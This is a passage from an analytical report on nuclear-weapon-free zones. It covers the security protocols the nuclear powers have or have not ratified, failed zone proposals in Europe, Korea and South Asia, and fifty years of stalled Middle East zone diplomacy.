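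The United States was punishing New Zealand for a policy on ships that the zone treaty did not require. This suggests that for other allies considering a zone, the terms on visits and transit can decide whether the alliance survives. New Zealand also needed American protection less than most allies did. No country was threatening it, so giving up that protection barely raised its chance of being attacked (p in the participation test). South Korea would have taken a greater risk by making the same choice.

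Australia's position has become more awkward since 2021, when it agreed with the United States and the United Kingdom to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS partnership. All three governments maintain that this is compatible with the treaty, which bans nuclear explosives but not reactors. Pacific officials told Samuel and colleagues they were uneasy about the arrangement, which many in the region think violates the treaty's spirit. The same officials were cautious about pressing the United States to ratify the protocols, because they expected little result and did not want the friction. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons and which still relies on it for defence, nevertheless joined the zone in March 2025.

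### Southeast Asia

All ten states then in Southeast Asia signed the Treaty of Bangkok in December 1995. Seven belonged to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the other three were about to join. The treaty has been in force since March 1997, but no nuclear-weapon state has signed its protocol, so this is the clearest case of a zone without guarantees. Two members, the Philippines and Thailand, are American allies, but most of the others have no nuclear power pledged to defend them.

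The wide sea area that the treaty covers is only part of the trouble. ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, a paper for the new UN study of the zones, lists three obstacles:

- The states around the South China Sea disagree about where their continental shelves and exclusive economic zones run, so a power that signed would not know exactly where its duties began.
- The treaty might restrict the passage of nuclear-powered ships through waters in which the law of the sea gives them freedom of navigation.
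- The protocol would forbid the powers to use nuclear weapons anywhere inside the zone, or from inside it against targets elsewhere.

The last of these requires much more than a normal negative security assurance. Suppose an American submarine is patrolling the exclusive economic zone of the Philippines. An ordinary protocol would only bar the United States from using nuclear weapons against the zone's members. The Bangkok protocol would also bar the submarine from using them against a target in Northeast Asia or a hostile fleet nearby. The promise would protect other powers as well as the members, which Spector and Ohlde identified in 2005 as one of the nuclear-weapon states' worries. NTI's *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)* likewise attributes the lack of signatures largely to American and French objections, among them that the assurances are too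 unequivocal.

Procedure has made agreement with the nuclear powers harder. One view Samuel and colleagues heard was that ASEAN did not consult the powers closely enough while drafting the treaty, and that serious talks began only around 2012. ASEAN's chair is responsible for continuing those talks, and the position passes to another country every year.

Those talks produced partial agreement on the text, then stalled over reservations, which are statements a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or modify how part of it applies to that state. Russia, France and the United Kingdom submitted reservations, which ASEAN would not accept. ASEAN also wanted all five powers to sign together, so any one of them could delay the rest. In July 2023, its foreign ministers agreed to explore letting a power sign alone if it first promised in writing to make no reservations.

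China seemed ready to sign the protocol without reservation in July 2025, when Malaysia's foreign minister announced that it had committed to do so, according to TRT World's *China to sign treaty on Southeast Asia nuclear weapons free zone*. Malaysian state media had reported a week earlier that Russia had also agreed to sign and that the United States was still reviewing the matter. But China had already announced in April 2004 that it had "reached agreement" with ASEAN on the protocol. China would also give up less than the other nuclear powers by signing, since it already promises every country that it will not use nuclear weapons first.

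At about the same time, ASEAN was considering whether it could accept reservations after all. Malaysian officials described a technical review of the question (VietnamPlus, *ASEAN conducts technical review relating to SEANWFZ protocol*). In April 2026 a British minister, Doughty, told the UN General Assembly that Britain would keep talking to ASEAN about "a path" to signature (*This Treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*). The zone's commission reviewed progress again in Manila on 20 July (Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Minister for Foreign Affairs Participates in the Meeting*, 2026). By early December, no nuclear power appeared to have signed.

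ASEAN could perhaps have had qualified promises years ago. Spector and Ohlde argued that its members had to decide whether their principles about the sea mattered more to them than a binding assurance. The members have mostly held to their principles, which suggests they see little danger of nuclear attack by any of the five nuclear powers.

### Africa

African governments declared in 1964 that they were ready to renounce nuclear weapons by treaty. France had been testing in the Algerian Sahara, and African governments feared that the superpowers would draw the continent into their rivalry. South Africa's secret arsenal was then an obstacle until its government dismantled it. The Treaty of Pelindaba opened for signature in 1996. Nuclear powers usually ratify their guarantees after a zone's treaty takes effect, but France, China and the United Kingdom had ratified Pelindaba's non-use protocol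 by 2001, and the treaty did not receive the 28 African ratifications it needed until 2009.

In 2005, when the African treaty still needed nine ratifications to enter into force, Spector and Ohlde warned that the nuclear powers could cite the delay as evidence that African demands for binding assurances lacked urgency. A more charitable explanation is that nearly all the African states had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so ratifying a second ban was probably a low priority for small foreign ministries. Under either explanation, fear of nuclear attack was not driving these states to ratify. By April 2026, 43 of the 53 signatories had ratified.

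When the United States signed the African protocol, it attached the condition that it would not rule out using any weapon in its arsenal to respond to an attack with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Spector and Ohlde thought this made little practical difference, because almost all the zone's members have joined the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. A territorial dispute has been harder to set aside. The treaty's map covers Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a large American military base, which belongs to an archipelago that both Mauritius and Britain have claimed. According to Samuel and colleagues, the African Commission on Nuclear Energy, which oversees the zone, has no settled procedure for raising such questions with outside powers.

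### Central Asia

Four of the nuclear powers have ratified the protocol to the Central Asian zone, even though the zone borders Russia and China, and Kazakhstan had inherited a large Soviet arsenal and the test site at Semipalatinsk. Samuel and colleagues attribute this largely to geography and drafting. The five members have no ocean coast, so disputes about warships and exclusive economic zones hardly arise, and the negotiators defined the territory narrowly to avoid border disputes. Members must also accept stricter inspections than in other zones.

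The nuclear powers resisted the Central Asian zone less than the Southeast Asian one. Several Central Asian members were allied with Russia under a 1992 collective security treaty, and the zone treaty left earlier agreements intact. The United States, the United Kingdom and France feared that Russia could use the 1992 treaty to bring nuclear weapons back in a crisis. They voted against a General Assembly resolution welcoming the zone in 2006, and all five powers signed the protocol only in May 2014, five years after the zone treaty had entered into force.

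The members of the Central Asian zone had other guarantees in the meantime. Kazakhstan had received written assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia in 1994, when it agreed to give up its inherited weapons, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan are still in the Russian-led alliance. Central Asia is therefore weaker evidence than Southeast Asia that states will accept a ban without protection. American ratification was still missing at the treaty's twentieth anniversary in September 2026. *Central Asia Marks 20 Years of Its Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that the region marked the anniversary with a renewed call for disarmament.

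### Mongolia

During the Cold War, Mongolia hosted Soviet bases, which made it a possible nuclear target. After the Soviet troops left, it declared itself free of nuclear weapons in 1992 and spent the next twenty years looking for a legal form for that status. It explored joining the future Central Asian zone, but it shares no border with any of the five members, and there were also legal difficulties. It also proposed a treaty with Russia and China, broader arrangements with all five nuclear powers, and a role for the Security Council. None of these produced a binding assurance.

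Mongolia did as much as it could alone by passing a law in February 2000 that banned the stationing and transit of nuclear weapons and applied to individuals, companies and foreigners as well as the state. That October, the five powers responded with a joint statement on security assurances for Mongolia. They went a little further in the parallel declarations of 2012, pledging to respect its status and not to contribute to any act that would violate it. They also took care to describe Mongolia's case as unique.

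Samuel and colleagues regard this outcome as a gap in the system. Other neutral or landlocked states, some of them close to nuclear powers, have no zone to join. The powers tell these states that nobody intends to threaten them, but refuse to put this in a treaty. Mongolia, however, banned nuclear weapons by law before it received the powers' first joint statement, and it kept the ban after failing to get stronger guarantees. Building its own bomb was hardly a realistic alternative for a country between Russia and China.

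### How much do the missing promises matter?

Samuel and colleagues studied the zones for Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. They consulted representatives of every existing zone, members of the UN expert group, diplomats and independent specialists, and concluded that a zone can be effective even when the nuclear powers have not all ratified its protocols. Officials in several regions said the more immediate gain was confidence in their neighbours, which meant they no longer had to plan for the country next door acquiring nuclear weapons or hosting another state's. Southeast Asian participants could recall only one real test of their zone, around 2010, when reports alleged that Myanmar was interested in nuclear weapons. They thought the treaty had held up well.

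In the terms of the participation test, these officials were saying that B, the benefit of joining, exceeded the added risk even without a guarantee. That is plausible for Latin America and Southeast Asia, but the evidence is weak. Many of the people consulted represent the zones and have reason to think well of them, and nobody can observe how many Southeast Asian states would have sought nuclear weapons without a treaty. The British government, which has yet to sign its own protocol in Southeast Asia, paid for the study. Samuel and colleagues still urge the powers to ratify the outstanding protocols, to review old reservations written for different strategic conditions, and to keep discussing them with the zones in the meantime.

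Advocates of binding assurances propose a single global treaty that would extend negative assurances to every state without nuclear weapons, whether or not it belongs to a zone. In the Lowy Institute's *The nuclear pledge that costs nothing* (2026), Tayyaba Khurshid, a researcher at a Pakistani institute, argues that most members of the Conference on Disarmament support such a treaty and that it would not require anyone to move a warhead. Khurshid also argues that it would give non-nuclear states a reason to stay non-nuclear even when governments change. Khurshid thinks it could reassure South Korea, Japan and Germany, where interest in a national nuclear option has grown as confidence in American protection has weakened.

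The argument is stronger for states such as Ukraine and Iran, which face a nuclear-armed opponent and have no nuclear ally, than for South Korea, Japan and Germany. South Korea worries mainly about North Korea, which would have to join the treaty and comply with it for the pledge to help. Japan and Germany also fear conventional attack, which a pledge about nuclear weapons would not cover. The Western powers expect the pledge to weaken the protection they extend to these allies.

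Spector and Ohlde saw the zones as a way around this disagreement, because the nuclear powers could accept binding limits in one region without accepting them everywhere. They calculated that if all the protocols then open or in preparation took effect, more than half of the NPT's non-nuclear members would have a binding assurance, including nearly four-fifths of the Non-Aligned Movement, the bloc of mostly developing countries that presses hardest for a global treaty. The bloc was not persuaded, and a Nigerian speaker at the NPT conference in 2000 welcomed the zones but insisted that they should not prevent a general treaty. The regional route leaves out the Middle East and South Asia, where the danger is greater, and none of its protocols provides for commitments by India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

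The global treaty has made no progress either, including when the Conference on Disarmament discussed negative assurances again in June 2026. The Conference works by consensus, so one member can block a negotiation, and some hold back on this subject until they get movement on another. China and Pakistan favour a binding text, while the United States, France and the United Kingdom prefer unilateral declarations. The NPT review conference in May also failed, and according to Inter Press Service, its final draft weakened much of the language on the nuclear states' obligations.

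The UN's new study of the zones may eventually provide more detail on which promises their members value. The General Assembly ordered it in December 2024 in resolution 79/241, which passed by 166 votes to 1, and asked for recommendations on existing zones and possible new ones, including in the Middle East. The resolution allowed for up to 25 experts, but UNODA kept the group smaller because the UN was short of money. Governments submitted their views in 2025. The experts were due to finish meeting in July, but their study does not seem to have appeared by early December.

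## Why did zones proposed across military front lines fail?

Today's zones lie in regions where no two nuclear-armed alliances faced each other at close range. Governments have also proposed zones where rival armies faced each other, mainly in divided Germany, in divided Korea and between India and Pakistan. None of these proposals produced a working ban. Some of the states relied on the weapons they would have had to give up or send home, and their opponents would have kept large armies or missiles just beyond the boundary.

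### The Rapacki Plan

On 2 October 1957 Poland's foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, told the UN General Assembly that Poland would ban nuclear weapons from its territory if both German states did the same. Czechoslovakia soon offered to join. Poland wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from the West German army. West Germany had belonged to NATO since 1955 and did not recognise Poland's western border, which ran through land that had been German until 1945. In December 1957 NATO's leaders decided to equip more allied forces with tactical nuclear weapons, whose warheads would stay in American custody.

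Poland set out the details in a memorandum of 14 February 1958, reproduced in CVCE's *The Rapacki Plan (Warsaw, 14 February 1958)* (2012). The four states would not make, store or import nuclear weapons, or let anyone install them or their launchers. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France would keep nuclear weapons away from their own troops in the zone and would not supply any to its governments. Other countries with troops there would accept the same duties. As a guarantee, the nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons against any target in the zone, a commitment known as a negative security assurance.

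Inspectors would work on the ground and from the air, with permanent control posts. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could both appoint them, and neutral countries might take part. They would check the bans but not the promise of non-use, which nobody can inspect in advance. Poland also suggested that states could make separate declarations instead of signing a common treaty, which would have spared Western governments from signing anything alongside East Germany, a state they did not recognise.

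Western officials argued over whether the idea was really Polish. Rapacki (1958), in *File Note of Foreign Minister A. Rapacki*, recorded that the text came out of consultations in Moscow and included comments from Prague and East Berlin. But Poland also had its own reasons. American officials suspected that Poland feared a Soviet demand for nuclear bases on its soil if the build-up in West Germany continued. The historian Pasztor (2004), in *France, Great Britain, and Polish Conceptions of Disarmament, 1957-1964*, found that British officials eventually treated the question as secondary. One of them wrote that the initiative might be Polish, but "in practice we will have to deal with the Russians".

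### What the West objected to

The United States had decided against the proposal before the memorandum arrived. On 21 January 1958 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, sent the American mission at NATO a list of objections, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Vol. X, Part 1, FRUS, 1958-60*, a collection of diplomatic documents. Soviet conventional forces were much larger than NATO's, and since 1954 the alliance had planned to offset this by placing nuclear weapons with its front-line troops. Dulles also thought it very unlikely that Americans would tolerate keeping large forces in Germany without nuclear weapons. The French prime minister, Félix Gaillard, said publicly that the Americans would go home while the Russians could remain.

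The promise of non-use did not reduce this danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine-tenths of the risk to West Germany came from a conventional invasion. Even a perfectly reliable nuclear assurance would then remove only a tenth of the risk (g = 0.1 in the participation test). The Soviet Union would also have given up little by making the promise, since an army that expects to win with tanks has less need of nuclear weapons. In its note of 17 May, printed in Hansard, the British parliamentary record, Britain insisted that any nuclear reductions come with cuts to the Soviet lead in conventional weapons throughout central and eastern Europe.

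Missiles outside the zone raised a separate problem. The French foreign minister, Christian Pineau, told parliament in January 1958 that rockets now flew so far that the proposal had lost its practical military significance. French officials later added that inspectors would work in four countries but not in the Soviet Union, where the Eastern bloc produced its nuclear weapons. The ban would also have kept missiles with ranges of up to 3,000 kilometres out of West Germany, putting much of Soviet territory beyond their reach. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in mid-1958, wanted any zone to extend to the Urals. He asked what would stop an aggressor from crossing an undefended Germany by surprise.

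These two military arguments are compatible. Long-range missiles reduced what the zone's inhabitants would gain from a ban, and the Soviet army determined what NATO would lose by it. Poland's envoy at the UN nevertheless thought the arguments contradicted each other, according to a January 1958 report published as the University of Maryland's *Unsigned File Note* (1958). He reasoned that if missiles made a narrow zone worthless, removing weapons from it could hardly weaken NATO.

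The Western powers also refused to settle military questions in Germany separately from its political future. They held that security in Europe depended on reunification, and Dulles objected that the plan would entrench Germany's division. The plan would also impose limits on one NATO member that did not apply to the others. French officials feared that a neutral Germany might turn to Moscow in the hope of reunification. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, confirmed in March 1958 that reunification had nothing to do with the zone and was a matter for the two German states.

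In a reply that reached Warsaw on 3 May, the Americans called the Polish proposals too limited to reduce the danger of nuclear war and pointed out that nobody had the technology to detect existing warheads. In his *Record of Conversation with US Ambassador on May 3, 1958*, Poland's deputy foreign minister, Winiewicz (1958), wrote that he immediately defended a limited zone as a more realistic first step, because general disarmament had proved very hard to negotiate, and said that talks on conventional forces could follow. He also reminded the ambassador that the West had recently rejected a Soviet plan to limit both kinds of weapon at once. The ambassador tried to reassure him that any nuclear weapons for West German forces would remain under American command.

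### The two-stage revision

That autumn, Rapacki changed the order of the steps. In the first stage, nobody would produce nuclear weapons in the zone, and forces there without them would not acquire any. NATO and the Warsaw Pact would then negotiate cuts in conventional forces. In the second stage, they would make those cuts and remove all remaining nuclear weapons at the same time. Rapacki (1958) specified in *Code Message No. 11027 from Foreign Minister Rapacki to Milnikiel (London)* that American, British and Soviet troops in Germany would keep their nuclear weapons during the first stage. He announced the new version to the press on 4 November.

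| Western objection | What the revision changed |
|---|---|
| NATO's troops would lose their nuclear weapons while the Soviet army kept its lead | They would keep existing weapons until both sides agreed on conventional cuts |
| Soviet forces could return faster than American ones | Nothing, since the cuts applied only inside the zone |
| Missiles and weapons factories lay outside the zone | Nothing |
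| The plan would entrench the division of Germany | Nothing |

The second of these objections was probably the hardest to answer. *The Times* of London pointed out that Soviet troops leaving the zone would stay close to it, whereas the Americans would have to withdraw across an ocean. Rapacki reported this to Moscow, along with warmer reactions from the opposition Social Democrats in West Germany and from Canadian diplomats (*Code Message No. 11789 from Foreign Minister Rapacki to Naszkowski (Moscow)*, 1958). The British complained that he had addressed journalists and opposition parties before governments. They had some reason to be suspicious, since in his October cable Rapacki called the revision a new variant of "tactical play" and told his ambassador to sound out Labour politicians so that they would believe they had influenced it.

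Western governments were not candid either. Pasztor shows that in February 1958 French diplomats worked on a counter-proposal that they expected Moscow to reject, so that the Soviet Union would take the blame. Britain and France opposed Poland's plan but privately shared its main aim. A British official told the French that month that neither country wanted nuclear weapons in German hands.

The first stage would have left every American and British weapon in Germany where it was, so it posed little immediate threat to NATO's defences. If the Soviet conventional lead had been the only obstacle, the West could have explored that stage and refused the second until it saw conventional cuts. It did not, which suggests that German politics and the unity of the alliance weighed at least as heavily. The Polish envoy had heard the same in New York, though from other diplomats and journalists, since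 he had no direct contact with American officials during those weeks. The West may also have had a military reason, because NATO had just decided to arm more of its members' forces with nuclear weapons and a freeze would have stopped this in West Germany.

The timing was also bad. By 17 November, NATO's members were discussing the new version as one of several Soviet moves connected with Berlin, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1958). Ten days later, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev issued an ultimatum over the city.

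Poland proposed a third version of its plan at the Geneva disarmament conference on 28 March 1962. States would first freeze nuclear weapons in the zone and eliminate the means of delivering them, then remove the weapons completely. They would also limit conventional forces. The United States rejected the plan within a week. In February 1964 Poland narrowed its proposal to a freeze alone, in a memorandum reproduced in CVCE's *Polish Government memorandum on the freezing of nuclear and thermonuclear armaments* (2012). Britain rejected this in May, and France maintained that it would upset the military balance.

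Poland eventually got much of what it wanted through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany signed it in 1969, giving up the option of its own bomb but keeping American troops and warheads on its territory. The treaty required West Germany to renounce a weapon it did not have, while the Rapacki Plan would also have removed the protection it relied on.

### The Nordic countries and the Central European corridor

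Scandinavia had no nuclear weapons to remove. Norway and Denmark belonged to NATO but refused to host nuclear weapons in peacetime, Finland was neutral and had renounced them in its 1947 peace treaty, and neutral Sweden had only a research programme. In May 1963 Finland's president, Urho Kekkonen, proposed that the four countries turn this situation into a formal zone through mutual declarations. His proposal did not depend on guarantees from the great powers. In 1978, worried that new cruise missiles might cross Nordic airspace in a war, he suggested that the Nordic countries negotiate a broader arrangement with the nuclear powers, including a promise of non-use.

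Norway and Denmark declined both times. They kept nuclear weapons out by their own choice and could change their minds in a crisis, which gave the Soviet Union a reason not to threaten them. A treaty would have removed that reason and gained them little, since the weapons were already absent. They also objected that the Soviet Union based many of its nuclear-armed submarines on the Kola peninsula, next to Norway but outside the proposed zone. Sweden also wanted a zone to affect nearby Soviet weapons. In 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, said that he might consider some measures on Soviet territory, but he did not specify them. The Kola submarines were part of the Soviet deterrent against the United States, so he could hardly have traded them for a promise from four small countries. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024.

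In its 1982 report, *Common Security*, an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme made a narrower proposal for Central Europe. NATO and the Warsaw Pact would withdraw battlefield nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and short-range missiles, from a corridor along their shared border, with a suggested depth of 150 kilometres on each side. Commanders with nuclear weapons near the front might feel pressure to use them before the enemy overran their positions, and the corridor would have given both sides more time. Each side's guarantee was the other's matching restraint, with some inspections on request.

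The Soviet Union welcomed the idea and proposed a corridor of 500 to 600 kilometres in total. That would have covered most of narrow West Germany, while Soviet territory lay hundreds of kilometres east of the corridor. The American and West German governments rejected the corridor at either width. Both sides could have moved the weapons back within hours or fired longer-range ones into the corridor from outside. NATO also still relied on battlefield weapons to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger armies.

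Those weapons left anyway, less than a decade later. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps eight days later. Neither leader asked for a treaty or inspections. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer and Soviet troops were leaving Central Europe, so NATO no longer needed nuclear artillery to stop an invasion. The nuclear withdrawal thus followed the removal of the conventional threat, which is roughly the order that Britain had demanded in 1958.

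### South Asia

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Later that year Pakistan asked the UN General Assembly to endorse a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia, and it brought the proposal back almost every year until the late 1990s. Pakistan wanted the states of the region to renounce nuclear weapons together and the nuclear powers to promise not to use them there. From the late 1970s it added bilateral offers to India, including mutual inspections and simultaneous entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Together, the proposals would have combined matching restraint by the two rivals with a negative assurance from the nuclear powers.

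India rejected Pakistan's proposal for a South Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone because its main nuclear rival was China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964. China would have remained outside the ban and kept its arsenal. Indian diplomats argued that South Asia was not a separate region for this purpose and that all members of a zone had to agree to it before the UN endorsed it. China supported the proposal and was willing to promise not to use nuclear weapons, but that promise came from the state India feared. Matching restraint by Pakistan would have helped little, because India would still have lost its deterrent against China.

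Pakistan's own intentions were doubtful. It had begun a weapons programme in 1972, two years before it took its proposal for a zone to the UN, and it could expect India to refuse. Pakistan would still have gained if India had accepted. Its conventional forces were smaller than India's, but it would no longer have faced an Indian bomb. After both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Pakistan instead proposed limits on the two arsenals.

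### Korea

On the Korean peninsula, two hostile states did sign a ban. North Korea had called for a nuclear-free peninsula in 1980 and 1981, when the United States still kept nuclear weapons in the South. The United States removed them after a decision by President Bush in 1991, and in January 1992 the two Koreas signed a Joint Declaration on denuclearisation. They agreed not to test, make, receive, possess, store, deploy or use nuclear weapons. They also went further than existing zone treaties by renouncing plants for enriching uranium and for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

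North and South Korea never implemented the declaration. In *Regions That Say No*, Hamel-Green (2012) blames its design. Both sides had to agree to each inspection, and the declaration set out no procedure for dealing with violations. In the talks that followed, the South wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice, while the North demanded access to American bases. The declaration also had no protocol through which the nuclear powers could promise not to attack. Hamel-Green thinks such a promise might have given North Korea more reason to comply, since it feared American weapons on submarines and long-range missiles.

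A ratified guarantee against nuclear attack might have worked in North Korea's case, but later events give this idea only limited support. The United States offered assurances against nuclear attack in a 1994 agreement, which also promised North Korea reactors and fuel, and again in a 2005 joint statement. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. The failure of these assurances shows that a promise of non-use was never North Korea's only demand. It does not show that a ratified guarantee would also have failed, because the assurances were only political and came with many other disputes.

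Researchers have since proposed several zones for Northeast Asia. In a model treaty by the Japanese organisation Peace Depot, the two Koreas and Japan would renounce nuclear weapons, and the United States, Russia and China would promise not to use nuclear weapons against those three. The American scholar John Endicott led talks on a limited zone that would also have kept shorter-range nuclear weapons out of nearby parts of Chinese and Russian territory. Covering that territory partly met the objection de Gaulle had raised in Europe, but it required the nuclear powers to accept limits at home.

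Halperin, Hayes and Sigal (2018), in *A Korean Nuclear Weapons-Free Zone Treaty and Nuclear Extended Deterrence*, tried to combine a binding promise to North Korea with continued American protection of South Korea. They compared three forms of agreement:

- A regional treaty that included Japan would be the most durable but also the hardest to negotiate.
- An agreement between the two Koreas alone would be easier, but if it remained a declaration, a later American president could revoke the accompanying assurance overnight.
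- A treaty for the peninsula under UN auspices, open to Japan and Mongolia later, was the compromise they preferred.

The regional version borrowed a device from the Treaty of Tlatelolco. North Korea would join at the outset, but the treaty would not take effect for it until every party had ratified. The other members would waive that condition and be bound at once. North Korea would have a fixed period in which to disarm, and the others could leave if it did not. The nuclear powers would extend their assurances in step with its compliance. Once it had fully disarmed, the United States would be legally bound not to use nuclear weapons against it, even in response to a conventional attack on the South.

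Under this design, American extended deterrence would continue against Chinese and Russian nuclear threats, and would resume against North Korea as soon as it broke the treaty. Halperin and colleagues point out that extended deterrence has never obliged the United States to respond with nuclear weapons, and that Australia is both an American ally and a member of the South Pacific nuclear-free zone. They conclude that American extended deterrence and zone membership are legally compatible.

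The legal argument is convincing, but the military one is harder to make. South Korea would lose the nuclear part of its protection against a conventional attack, and its capital is within range of North Korean artillery. It could probably bear this loss better than West Germany could have in 1958, because its own forces and the American troops beside them are strong. North Korea would take the greater risk, since it would need years to rebuild its warheads, while the United States could restore its nuclear threat in a day. This difference makes the design acceptable to South Korea but less attractive to North Korea. The promise would also depend on the US Senate, which has so far approved protocols only for the Latin American zone. Halperin and colleagues acknowledged that North Korea might doubt that the Senate would approve the promise, and that nobody knew whether North Korea wanted a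 binding assurance.

At a summit in Singapore in June 2018, Donald Trump promised security guarantees and Kim Jong Un committed to working towards denuclearisation, but their next meeting, in Hanoi, collapsed over sanctions. In 2022 North Korea passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible, and in 2023 it wrote its nuclear policy into the constitution. In 2024 it abandoned the goal of reunification and signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia. Kim said in September 2025 that he would talk to the United States only if it stopped demanding denuclearisation. As of late 2026, North Korea still has its arsenal, South Korea still depends on the American nuclear umbrella, and no treaty has established a zone on the peninsula.

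### Keeping missiles out of Europe

The most recent attempt in Europe concerned the missiles that carry warheads. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 because Russia had deployed a missile, the 9M729, that NATO said could fly farther than 500 kilometres. Russia said its range was only 480 kilometres.

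In September 2019 Vladimir Putin proposed a moratorium under which neither side would deploy such missiles in Europe. NATO rejected the offer as not credible, because Russia had already deployed the 9M729 and NATO had no equivalent. Under equal terms, NATO would have given up a future option while Russia kept the missiles it had. In October 2020 Putin went further and offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO took reciprocal steps. He also suggested inspections of the missile in Kaliningrad and of American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland, which Russia suspected could launch cruise missiles.

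This version came closer to restraining both sides equally, but geography still favoured Russia. It could have driven mobile launchers back from beyond the Urals in days or weeks, while the United States would have had to ship its missiles across the Atlantic and find allies willing to host them. In December 2021, with its troops massing near Ukraine, Russia proposed two draft treaties that would have barred each side from placing these missiles where they could reach the other's territory. In the same drafts, Russia demanded that NATO stop enlarging and withdraw allied forces from its eastern members, which NATO would not accept. The United States did offer to discuss ways to confirm that the Romanian and Polish sites held no cruise missiles, in exchange for similar access to two bases in Russia. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later.

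In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced plans to station American intermediate-range missiles in Germany from 2026. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium, and blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia. By the end of the year Russia had stationed the Oreshnik in Belarus, which borders three NATO members.

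## Why has the Middle East zone produced no treaty in fifty years?

In 1974 Iran and Egypt asked the UN General Assembly to endorse a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but outside experts think it built its first in the late 1960s and now has about 90. It is the only state in the region that has not joined the NPT. Every government there, including Israel's, supports the zone in principle, but for five decades they have disagreed about the order of steps. Israel wants peace and recognition before it discusses disarmament, while the Arab states and Iran want it to disarm first.

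### From the first proposal to the bargain of 1995

Iran and Egypt proposed the zone in 1974, when Iran, still under the Shah, was planning a large nuclear power programme and Egypt had fought a war with Israel the year before. The General Assembly adopted their text as resolution 3263, and Nakamitsu (2026) notes in *Progress and Prospects for the Conference* that it has adopted a resolution on the subject every year since. Israel abstained at first. In 1980 it joined the consensus, but insisted that the region's states negotiate the zone directly with one another, as Latin America's had done. A year later, Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Iraq, an NPT member, that was under IAEA safeguards. In resolution 487, which Arab governments still cite, the Security Council condemned the attack and called on Israel to accept safeguards on its own facilities.

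In April 1990 Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, proposed widening the zone from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction, including chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and Saddam Hussein had just threatened Israel with them. The wider ban made the exchange more balanced because some Arab states would also have to give something up. Egypt still links chemical and nuclear disarmament by refusing to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, the global ban, while Israel stays outside the NPT. Israel signed the convention in 1993 but has not ratified it.

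Israel and several Arab states began direct talks in 1992 in a working group on Arms Control and Regional Security, which grew out of the Madrid peace conference. They made progress on modest measures, such as advance notice of military exercises and ways to prevent incidents at sea. Egypt wanted to put nuclear weapons on the agenda, but Israel would discuss them only after a lasting peace with the whole region, including Iran, Iraq and Libya, which were not included in the talks, and Syria, which stayed away. The group stopped meeting in 1995. The General Assembly's annual resolution on the zone still noted the importance of the group's activities thirty years later.

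Also in 1995, the NPT's members had to decide whether to extend the treaty beyond its initial 25 years. Arab states could have contested a permanent extension while Israel remained outside the treaty. They let it pass without a vote, as part of a package that included a resolution on the Middle East. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored that resolution, which called for practical steps towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The Arab states faced Fearon's commitment problem. Their concession was immediate and permanent, whereas the sponsors had promised only to make an effort later, and once the treaty was permanent the Arab states could no longer threaten to withhold their consent.

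### The conference that never met

The sponsors did little for fifteen years. In 2010 the NPT's members agreed that the three sponsors and the UN Secretary-General would convene a conference on the zone in 2012. Israel, which had no vote because it is not a member, called the document "deeply flawed" the next day. A Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, took charge of the preparations in October 2011. Iran announced on 6 November 2012 that it would attend, but on 23 November the United States announced that the conference could not take place.

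The organisers disagreed about the reasons, as their statements in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) show. The United States cited turmoil in the region, Iran's defiance of its nuclear obligations and the lack of agreed terms for a meeting. It would not support a conference that pressured or isolated any state. Russia considered a delay justified only if the region's states consented and the organisers set a new date, no later than April 2013. Britain wanted more preparation and more direct contact between the governments concerned.

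Israel and several Arab states met five times in Switzerland between October 2013 and June 2014 to settle the agenda and rules for a conference. By Israel's account, it accepted the invitation eight months before the Arab states did, and the talks ended because the Arab delegates said they needed new instructions. The Arab states accused Israel of obstructing every serious attempt to prepare a conference. They wanted the conference to deal with weapons of mass destruction, while Israel wanted it to also cover conventional threats and regional security.

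At the 2015 NPT review conference, Arab states pressed for a conference with a fixed deadline. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft, and the meeting ended without a result. The Arab states then went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2018, the Assembly adopted decision 73/546 over American and Israeli opposition. The decision requires the Secretary-General to convene a one-week conference every year until the participants complete a treaty.

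### Each side asks the other to go first

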